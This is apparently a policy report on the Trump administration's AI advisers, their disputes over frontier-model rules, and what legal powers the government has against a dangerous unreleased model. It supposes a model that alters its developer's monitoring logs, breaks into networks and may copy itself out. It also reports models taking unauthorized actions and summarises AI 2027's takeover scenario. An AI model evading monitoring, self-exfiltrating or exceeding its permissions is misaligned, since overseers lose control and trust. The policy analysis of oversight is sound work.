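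Still, the experts' description fits both the September accord, which leaves audit standards to its signatories, and the draft bill that Anthropic circulated. Congress relies on companies for drafting help partly because it pays for so few experts of its own. The two super PAC networks spent $21.3 million on Bores's primary, about twice what Congress gave the Commerce Department's testing center for the year.

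## The president's AI advisers

Trump made most of the important decisions on frontier AI himself, after talking to a fairly small group of people. The group includes officials with legal powers, aides who can only advise him, and executives who can reach him by phone. Most accounts of what they told him come from anonymous officials, who were often on one side of the argument.

### The officials

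On 5 December 2024, Trump named David Sacks, a venture capitalist, as his AI and crypto "czar", a post that Fortune (2024) described as newly created. Sacks's power came from Trump's confidence in him and from orders directing agencies to consult him, but he could not issue rules or licenses. According to The Information, when Trump signed his first AI order in January 2025, he turned to Sacks and asked, "That should take us to the forefront, right?"

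Sacks gave up the post in late March 2026 but co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of up to 24 people. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes only an advisory role for the council. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* that Sacks's colleague Krishnan, a former Andreessen Horowitz partner who helped shape the AI Action Plan, planned to leave at the end of June to start an AI policy institution outside government.

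| Person | Post and dates | Formal power over AI | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | AI and crypto czar, January 2025 to March 2026 | Advice only | Outside adviser and council co-chair |
| Michael Kratsios | Science adviser; head of the White House science office since March 2025 | Helps write plans and proposals for laws | In post |
| Sriram Krishnan | Senior AI policy adviser, early 2025 to June 2026 | Advice only | Outside government |
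| JD Vance | Vice president since January 2025 | None of his own; sits on the Super Intelligence Force | In office |
| Susie Wiles | Chief of staff, January 2025 to November 2026 | Managed the president's staff and coordinated agencies | In Trump's political operation |
| Stephen Miller | Chief of staff since 9 November 2026 | Same as Wiles | In post |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary since January 2025 | Shares the lead on the testing framework; runs the vulnerability clearinghouse | In post |
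| Howard Lutnick | Commerce secretary since February 2025 | Export licenses and the testing center | In post |
| Sean Cairncross | National Cyber Director from August 2025 | Coordinates cybersecurity policy | Departure announced in November |
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence since August 2026 | Oversees the intelligence agencies; leads the Super Intelligence Force | In post, with a temporary cyber role as well |

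Kratsios has a White House office, but the regulatory powers belong to Lutnick, who works outside the White House. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Axios, September 2026) reported that their staffs were competing for control of AI policy. One source called Kratsios's office a shop of "thinkers". A White House spokesperson called the story "fake news" and said the two offices were running the G20 meeting together.

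Lutnick's standing has risen and fallen. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), colleagues had complained that he strayed from the administration's message on television and did not fully understand his department's responsibilities. In June he signed the export-control letter to Anthropic, and a senior official praised him for "fixing a problem". Five months later, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote his department's new chip rule.

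Bessent became involved because AI-assisted hacking threatened banks. He does not directly oversee AI testing, but Amazon went to him with its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models. (Amazon invests in Anthropic and also develops competing models.) Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. The White House said the two men were working closely together.

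Vance has consistently opposed strict AI rules in public. He told an international summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and at the signing of the September accord he defended working with companies. His own influence on Trump is hard to detect because he has usually argued for what Trump already wanted.

As chief of staff, Wiles could settle disputes between departments before they reached Trump. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* says she was the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months. She probably grew into the role, since Axios wrote in June that she had not usually been involved in daily AI policy. *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles* (Whisnant, 2026) reports that Miller replaced her six days after Republicans lost control of Congress. He is known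 mainly for his work on immigration.

Clayton became director of national intelligence on 3 August. He had been a federal prosecutor and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (ODNI, *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence*, 2026). Trump put him in charge of the AI task force in October, and in November chose him to run Cairncross's office until the Senate acts on Kirsten Davies's nomination (DiMolfetta, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, 2026). The arrangement may reduce rivalry between the offices, but it leaves him with three demanding jobs.

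### Executives with access

In March 2026 Trump appointed Jensen Huang, Mark Zuckerberg and Marc Andreessen to the science council but left out Elon Musk and Sam Altman, as Fortune (2026) reported. Membership is a poor guide to who has access to the administration. Musk had quarreled publicly with Trump in June 2025, but two months after the council appointments he was among the last people to speak to Trump before the planned signing of the testing order. Altman had announced Stargate, a huge data center project, with Trump at the White House in January 2025, and in 2026 he negotiated the release of GPT-5.6 with Bessent and Lutnick.

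Huang has had the most visible access to Trump. In September 2026 he interrupted a live interview at a conference run by the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, to take a call from the president. Basu (2026) reports in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* that the audience cheered as Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "hoax".

Zuckerberg may have had the idea for the September accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said Zuckerberg began thinking about what became the accord at a White House state dinner the week before. If so, one of the companies the accord is supposed to restrain helped design it. But this account rests on a single unnamed source and does not establish who wrote the text.

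Andreessen's influence is harder to trace to particular conversations. His firm lobbied to override state AI laws, and Krishnan worked there before joining the White House. This gave the firm a sympathetic listener in government, but someone with Krishnan's views might have joined the administration anyway.

### The industry's opponents and Dario Amodei

Steve Bannon, who was Trump's chief strategist in 2017 and now hosts a popular podcast, wants much stricter rules for AI. He told Mitchell (2026), in *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, that the argument over AI was "by far the most brutal fight in Washington". In May he and more than 60 other Trump supporters signed a letter asking the president to test and approve powerful models before release. Senator Josh Hawley has proposed a law with a similar aim.

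Bannon and Hawley can both claim to speak for many Republican voters. In a May poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, 79% of Republicans favored government safety tests before release. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports both the letter and the poll. But the two men have had more success in Congress, where they helped defeat the moratorium on state laws, than with Trump. Voters' views probably matter less to a president who cannot run again than to a senator facing reelection.

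Trump's advisers have targeted Dario Amodei and, at times, worked with him. Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win rules that would favor it, and Hegseth tried to cut the company off from government contractors. In the spring of 2026, Bessent met Amodei to find a way forward, according to WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*, and Wiles helped reopen communication with the company.

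By September Amodei was signing the accord alongside Trump. His arguments for regulation had not changed, so he seems to have regained access mainly because Mythos alarmed officials and they wanted to use it. Even with access, he did not get the policy he had asked for, which would have given the government power to block dangerous models.

### Who prevailed in six decisions

| Decision | What advisers and outsiders wanted | What the administration did | Who lost | Evidence |
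|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales to China, late 2025 | Huang and Sacks favored sales; Rubio, Greer and Lutnick opposed selling Blackwell chips | Trump allowed the H200 but not Blackwell | Huang, on Blackwell | Anonymous sources for the advisers' objections |
| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Sacks wanted to override them; Bannon and Hawley did not | Trump signed the order | Bannon and Hawley | Public statements and the order's text |
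| Break with Anthropic, February 2026 | Hegseth and Michael demanded all lawful uses of Claude; Amodei wanted two limits | Trump told agencies to stop using Claude | Amodei | Public posts and court records |
| Order on testing models, May to June 2026 | Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross wanted voluntary testing; Sacks opposed the draft; Bannon wanted mandatory approval | Trump postponed the order, then signed a version with a shorter review | Bannon; Sacks in part | Anonymous sources, except for Bannon's letter and some of Sacks's posts |
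| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Lutnick wanted tests first; Sacks opposed restricting leading models | Officials asked OpenAI to limit the release | Sacks | Sacks's public post; an anonymous source for Lutnick |
| Rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, November 2026 | The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule; Huang had long argued against tighter controls | Commerce issued the rule | Huang | Commerce's own announcement |

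Sacks has the best record of the outside advisers, but he does not always win. After officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, he wrote that Trump had been right to favor innovation and that "We deviate from that strategy at our peril" (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)). Earlier that month he had blamed Anthropic for the dispute over Fable 5. He may have seen that case as one company's failure and objected once the restrictions began to look like a general policy. The limits he objected to lasted only about two weeks.

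In September Sacks also spoke against creating a new AI regulator. Officials were considering one modeled on FINRA, the private body that polices US stockbrokers under government supervision. That month Trump chose the voluntary accord instead.

Economic adviser Kevin Hassett lost a more public dispute over AI reviews. After he compared future reviews to drug approvals in May, Wiles wrote that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" (Bloomberg Law's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026)). Sacks also played down the idea. Hassett soon told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs" (Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026)).

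Sacks usually pushed Trump in a direction Trump already favored. Bessent and Wiles had to persuade him to sign the June order just after he had rejected it, so that order is probably better evidence of influence than most of Sacks's victories. But Mythos also made the danger easier to believe, which helped their case.

The anonymous accounts also conflict. The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump's Sudden U-Turn*, which retells a Politico story, reports that Sacks wanted little regulation, Wiles and Bessent wanted voluntary reviews, and Hegseth and Michael wanted something stronger. But WIRED's sources said the Pentagon had played a lesser role and Michael mainly wanted early access to new models. Both accounts could be true if Pentagon leaders held strong views but did little to promote them.

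### How advice reaches Trump

The people who draft an order decide which choices Trump sees. Officials from several departments spent weeks negotiating the testing order in the spring of 2026 and briefed the leading AI companies on it. A senior official told Politico that all the companies had agreed to abide by the voluntary reviews. Sacks, who had left the czar's post, still attended official briefings that week and reportedly said he would not oppose the order.

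An adviser who speaks to Trump last can undo that work, at least for a while. Sacks called Trump on 21 May and argued that voluntary reviews would become a licensing system in practice and that a future administration could easily make them mandatory. Trump put off the signing that day.

After the call, one official insisted that the order was "postponed", not canceled, and Wiles took charge of the group trying to revive it. Another official told WIRED that ending the infighting "only matters if it gets Trump to yes". The group won his approval within two weeks by shortening the review, a real concession to Sacks's side, while keeping most of the draft. Control of the draft therefore mattered more than the last phone call.

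Staff appointments have a slower effect. After Sacks and Krishnan withdrew from daily work, Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, who had worked with them on overriding state AI laws, continued to promote their views inside the White House. Cairncross's head of policy, Thomas Lind, was also preparing to leave in June, which Axios described as a further loss of technical expertise. When few officials understand the technology, the president's staff depend more on what companies tell them.

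Trump passed over Sacks's circle when he chose a new AI czar. In September people in Washington were suggesting Chamath Palihapitiya, who hosts *All-In* with Sacks. Trump chose Jay Clayton instead, as Duster (2026) reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. Clayton had earned Trump's trust by handling other problems. In June Trump had picked him as national intelligence chief to end an uproar over Trump's first choice, and a corporate lawyer described Clayton to Bloomberg Law as "an adult in the room" (Bloomberg Law's *Trump Taps Wall Street ‘Adult in the Room’ to Quell DC Uproar* (2026)). According to Curi (2026) in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, Clayton's first task was to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

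Personal friendship with Trump lets some people skip the usual process entirely. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported that by mid-September senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible safeguards, while Trump was telling Huang's audience that the danger was a hoax. White House spokesperson Kush Desai told Axios that Trump listens to many experts, and credited his "open line of communication with tech leaders" with widening America's technological lead. Such calls can give the president useful information, but his officials may not hear what a caller said or get a chance to correct it.

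### Conflicts of interest

Federal criminal law generally bars government employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, unless they get a waiver. Sacks served as a "special government employee", a category for people the government expects to work no more than 130 days a year. They can keep outside jobs, and Sacks remained a partner in his investment firm, Craft Ventures.

The White House gave Sacks two ethics waivers in 2025, one for crypto and one for AI. He and his firm had sold more than $200 million of crypto investments before the first waiver. That November, the New York Times reported that he still had 708 technology investments, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI. That count may overstate the conflict, because many software companies now describe themselves as AI companies. But Sacks helped write policies that could raise the value of the whole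 sector, so he could benefit without favoring any particular company.

Sacks's spokeswoman called the conflict-of-interest narrative false. She said he had followed the rules for special government employees, that federal ethics officials had told him which AI investments to sell, and that his service had cost him money. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, accuses him in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) of steering AI policy to benefit the industry. His views on regulation fit his investments, but he might well hold the same views without them.

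The conflicts of interest on the science council are more obvious, since Huang and Zuckerberg advise on policies that affect companies they run and partly own. The reason to appoint them is their knowledge of the industry. Federal law generally requires advisory committees to have balanced membership and hold public meetings, which gives outsiders some chance to see what members recommend.

Miller's wife, Katie, was handling press for Musk's xAI in July 2025, according to Fortune (2025), but stopped working for Musk that summer to start a podcast. There is no public evidence that her work affected Miller's advice.

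The newest dispute is over Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, whom Trump chose in November to lead CISA. The agency helps run the testing framework and is a Palantir customer. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said ethics rules would normally help but the administration had weakened them. A cybersecurity executive who had worked with LoSapio defended his integrity and said political pressure would not intimidate him (Starks (2026), in *CISA director pick already drawing concern from Hill Dems over Palantir connection*). LoSapio needs Senate confirmation, so senators can ask what Palantir shares he owns and whether he will sell them.

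Ethics law places far fewer limits on private calls to the president. An executive with no government post can urge Trump to drop a rule that would cost the executive's company billions, without selling shares or getting a waiver. Musk was in roughly that position in May 2026.

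## What the government could do about a dangerous model, step by step

Most federal interventions in 2025 and 2026 concerned models that companies were selling or about to release. A model can be dangerous earlier, while only its developer's staff are using it, and the government can do much less about it at that stage.

Suppose an American company has been using an unreleased model for six weeks to write code and run experiments. The company's safety staff discover that the model can break into well-defended networks and has been altering the logs they use to monitor it. They are not sure they could stop it from copying itself to outside servers. The executives want to keep using the model while they fix the problem, because a competitor is close behind.

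A milder version of this has already happened. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had limited its employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company also delayed a public release, partly because the model was more likely to take unauthorized actions such as hacking. Anthropic took these steps voluntarily, and no general federal law required them.

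### Detection and notification

The developer has to notice the problem first, and developers have sometimes been slow. Anthropic took two months to detect and report its model's false police tip, and the Education Department did not learn of the attempt on its website for 100 days. The agents in those cases left traces on other people's systems, but a model that alters its developer's own logs could go unnoticed for longer.

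The company then has to decide whether to tell anyone. It could volunteer the model for review under Trump's June order, but officials designed that process for models nearly ready for release.

California's SB 53 may require more. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer would then usually have 15 days to report the incident to the state, which may pass the report on to the federal government. The law also protects employees who take evidence of a catastrophic danger directly to federal officials. The federal government might therefore first learn about the model from California or from one of the developer's employees.

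A cooperative company could report the danger the same day. If the executives doubted that the law applied, the government might not find out for weeks, or at all.

### Verification, and the cryptography test

Officials would need to check the company's account before taking drastic action. The review of GPT-5.6 took about a month with OpenAI's full cooperation. The Commerce Department's testing center also took a month to publish its assessment of GLM-5.2, which included no tests for loss of control. Such tests are difficult because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test.

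The government recently responded faster to a technical discovery. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to resist future quantum computers. An unreleased Claude model had found a new quantum attack on the mathematics behind two federal standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Three days later, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

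The government had in fact had 17 days, however. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic gave drafts to federal officials and independent cryptographers on 16 November. The cryptographers, who formed a 21-member review group, published their assessment on the day the papers came out. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack is faster only asymptotically, meaning it overtakes older methods as the problem grows. Against the standards in use, it needs far more computation than attacks that are already impractical. The group estimated that it would take at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations.

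Cryptographers could check these results without access to the model that found them, because they had the mathematics. They also only had to determine whether the attack broke particular standards. In the hypothetical case, officials would have no proof to check and would have to run a model that might be hacking its surroundings. Seventeen days is therefore an optimistic estimate for full verification, although testers could probably confirm the hacking ability within a week.

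Verifying a danger is also much quicker than repairing the systems it threatens. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed other discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (*Feds*, 2026) could not tell whether this referred to Anthropic's papers, but Britain's cybersecurity agency has since described the two as separate. The NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. But under an order Trump signed in June, agencies have until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until 2031 to replace those systems' digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish the rest. If the hypothetical model could break into networks, officials could not count on fixing those networks before it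 or a similar model got out.

### The choice of legal power

No federal statute clearly lets officials order a company to stop using its own model because it is dangerous. Officials would have to use laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

| Power | Training and internal use | Release | Copies abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Reports and inspections; a halt is doubtful | Doubtful | No |
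| Export-control letter | Foreign staff only | Foreign users, and in practice everyone | Further transfers of controlled copies |
| Emergency economic powers | Only through a foreign interest | Foreign customers | American services to whoever holds the copy |
| Computer-crime law | If someone has committed a crime or is about to | Same | Only with foreign help |
| Contract pressure | If the company gives in | If the company gives in | Very little |
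| Informal request | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | Only through diplomacy |

**The Defense Production Act** would be most useful for finding out what is happening. The information-gathering section that Biden used lets the president demand reports and inspect a company's records, premises and property. Officials could use it to get the model's test results and logs, and perhaps to send in testers. But an inspection must serve the act's purpose of securing industrial supply for national defense, and the company could argue that investigating a runaway model does not.

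Using the act to stop the model would be harder, because Congress wrote its stronger powers mainly to get goods produced and delivered. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, putting the government first in line for an existing product is routine, but forcing a company to accept new work or allocating its services is largely untested. By default, a company may reject an order for something it does not supply, which includes a model it has never released.

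The allocation power is worded more broadly, and officials might argue that it lets them decide how the company uses its computers. They would be asking a court to accept that a law about increasing supply can also be used to shut something down. The maximum penalty for willful violations is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, so only the prison term would worry a large developer's executives.

The act was also due to expire at the end of September 2026. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) describes new spending under the act in October, which suggests that Congress extended it. Even if Congress did not, the power to demand information lasts for two years after the act expires.

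**An export-control letter** is the fastest formal tool. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the June letter to Anthropic cited a section of the 2018 export control law on "emerging and foundational technologies", not the weapons provision that some lawyers had expected. Under that section, Commerce can impose a control by telling a company that it needs a license. But the section applies to technologies that agencies have identified through a process that includes public comment. The government listed AI as a candidate in 2018, but there is no sign that it completed such a process for general-purpose models.

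The bigger weakness is that using a model remotely may not count as an export. The weights stay on the company's servers, and Rozenshtein notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software online. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to change this, but it has not become law. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog adds that Commerce's letter targeted the models themselves, not particular outputs, and that the export bureau has said potential access to controlled technology is not a "release".

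In the hypothetical case, there are no outside users to cut off. A letter would stop foreign employees from using the model but let American citizens and permanent residents continue. It might make the danger worse by removing researchers working on the fix.

**Emergency economic powers** come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president block transactions after declaring a national emergency. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act does not authorize tariffs, but it left the act's main blocking powers alone. The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda* quotes the dissent's observation that nobody disputed a president's power to impose quotas or total embargoes on imports in an emergency.

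The ruling still makes it riskier to base a new kind of AI control on the act's general wording. The act also requires a threat that comes largely from outside the United States, and property in which a foreigner has an interest. A model that an American company built and uses at home would not easily meet either condition, though foreign investors might satisfy the second. The act exempts "informational materials", which federal judges relied on in 2020 when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok. These powers would be more useful if a foreign group obtained a copy of the model, because the president could bar American cloud companies from serving that group.

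**Computer-crime law** could apply once the model has broken into someone else's system. Prosecutors would have to prove intent, which would be easier if executives knew about the hacking and kept the model running. They could also ask for an injunction. In 2011 the Justice Department used fraud and wiretapping laws to get a restraining order against the operators of Coreflood, a network of about two million infected computers. But a judge needs evidence that someone is breaking the law or about to, and possessing a dangerous model is not a federal crime.

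**Contract pressure** has no fixed legal limits on what officials can ask for, but they may not use it to punish a company for its speech. Two courts disagreed on this point in Anthropic's case. Threats also work badly against a company that expects to gain more from the model than from federal contracts.

Officials can make **an informal request** by phone, and it can cover anything, including an immediate halt to internal use. The company has no duty to agree, and a threat behind the request could be unlawful. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *NRA v. Vullo* that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. It is unclear whether that ruling protects a company's decision to run a model.

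Officials would probably start with a request, demand information under the Defense Production Act if the company resisted, and reserve the export letter for a planned release or a transfer abroad. How long they took would depend mostly on whether they agreed. Commerce's letter in June came only days after the center tested the model, while Trump's advisers took twelve days to revive the testing order after he postponed it.

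### Enforcement

Anthropic complied with the June letter within hours. It cut off all users because it could not reliably check their nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anyone with an account could see that it had complied.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's engineers have stopped using a model. To check, the government would need the company's logs, which this model may have altered, or people inside the building. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture what Johnson calls "employee-like access", and similar evaluators could confirm that a model was off. But they are there by agreement with the company and do not work for the government.

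If the model had already copied itself to other computers in the United States, the FBI could ask a judge for a warrant to delete the copies remotely. It did something similar in April 2021, when it removed hackers' access tools from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange servers without first asking the owners. That operation came about six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaws the hackers had used, and a spreading model could do a lot in that time.

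American warrants have no force abroad, so the government would have to ask foreign governments for help. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) credits the White House with steps toward an incident-reporting hotline with China. Such a hotline could help with a model running uncontrolled on Chinese servers, if Beijing believed the warning and chose to help rather than study the model.

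Judging by these precedents, the government could have an order or agreement in place about ten days after the discovery if the company reported the danger within a day, testers confirmed the main facts in a week and officials acted the next day. In a slow case, the model might go unnoticed for two months, the company might take 15 days to report it, testers a month to examine it, and advisers 12 days to agree. The whole sequence would then take nearly four months, and the company could be using the model throughout.

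### The court challenge

A company that objects can ask for a temporary restraining order, and Rozenshtein notes that courts can sometimes grant one within days. Anthropic got an injunction against the Pentagon's measures 17 days after it sued. Lower courts also ruled against Trump's tariffs in May 2025, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that those courts paused their rulings, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court decided the case almost nine months later.

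A court could therefore allow a dangerous model back into use within weeks, or leave an unlawful order in place for most of a year. Judges would probably be cautious about lifting restrictions on a model that its own developer had found dangerous. The company also has fewer grounds to challenge an export-control letter than most federal actions, because Congress exempted actions under the 2018 law from the usual judicial review of agency decisions. It could still argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

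The dispute may well end before a judge rules. After two weeks of controls on Anthropic's models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. Commerce lifted the remaining controls a few days later, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. A deal like this is quick but leaves the legal questions unresolved for the next case.

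### How a different government would handle the same case

A stricter stance would mainly change how the government learns of the danger and which legal power it uses. Amodei's November essay proposes a law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a way to pace frontier development as a whole. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested letting the Commerce center decide when a pause in training is warranted. Under such a law, the company would probably have to disclose the problem, and officials would not need to rely on a broad reading of the Defense Production Act. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before internal use, which might have caught the danger six weeks earlier.

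More capacity without new laws would mostly speed up verification. A center with cleared staff, secure computers and tests for loss of control might do in a week or two what now takes a month. Staff losses slow this work down. A NIST official told CyberScoop that his team had made progress on its queue of encryption products "in spite of the loss" of colleagues. But even an excellent testing center would not help if the company kept quiet.

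The response would depend on who advised Trump, even if the law and the facts stayed the same. David Sacks would probably have told him to leave the problem to the company, judging by his objection to the limits on GPT-5.6. Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles favored voluntary review. Pete Hegseth might have seen a model that breaks into well-defended networks as a weapon the Pentagon should have. The Defense Production Act is better suited to obtaining a product than to shutting one down. Which company made the model might matter too, given how differently officials treated Anthropic and OpenAI that summer.

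### Published scenarios

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, centers on a similar decision. A company called OpenBrain is using a model named Agent-4 for AI research when its safety team finds evidence that the model is working against it. Someone leaks the team's memo to the press, and alarmed officials join the company's leaders on an oversight committee. The committee has to decide whether to keep using the model, with China only a few months behind.

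The scenario has two endings, neither of which is a recommendation. In one, the committee accepts superficial fixes and keeps going, the AI systems gain control of the economy and the military, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone. In the other, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and replaces Agent-4 with models whose reasoning people can read. Humans stay in control, but a handful of officials and executives hold enormous power.

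The scenario is fictional, so it isn't evidence of how likely either outcome is, but it does identify a plausible weak point. Officials learn about the problem from a leak, and by then the company depends on the model and fears losing its lead. The second ending also relies on the president using the Defense Production Act to move computing power from rival companies to OpenBrain. In reality, those rivals would probably sue and have a good chance of at least delaying the transfer. Earlier notification might help more than any power used in the story, because stopping is easier before a company relies on a model.

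### More capacity and the danger of abuse

The case for a more capable government is fairly strong in this hypothetical. Officials who cannot examine a model themselves have to trust its developer, which wants to keep using it, or a competitor, which wants it stopped. They may also choose a cruder response than they need, as they did with the June letter.

Governments tend to use broad powers for more than their original purpose, though. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned a law for wartime mobilization into a general tool of economic intervention. The refinery funding in October is an example. A president with similarly broad power over AI models could use it against a company whose politics he disliked, and claim to have secret evidence of danger that nobody outside the government could check.

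Another danger is capture, in which the companies gain control of the policy meant to restrain them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was ahead of its rivals. A rule that slowed every company could protect the leader. Hiring its own experts would make the government less dependent on the companies' advice, but many of these experts would come from those companies and might expect to return.

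The most serious danger may be a government that can both control and use the strongest models. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders have always needed many people's help to seize power, and that AI systems loyal to a few could remove this check. An agency that tests a dangerous model to stop it may also discover how valuable the model is. The NSA is already in an awkward position because it both judges models' hacking abilities and conducts intelligence operations.

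Some kinds of government capacity are much easier to abuse than others. Requiring companies to report dangerous internal models, and employing staff who can test them, would give officials information but no control over the companies. The power to halt a model is riskier, but Congress could limit the risk by making each order expire after a few weeks unless a judge renewed it. The power to take over a model and run it would be the most dangerous, and the government would not need it in the hypothetical case.
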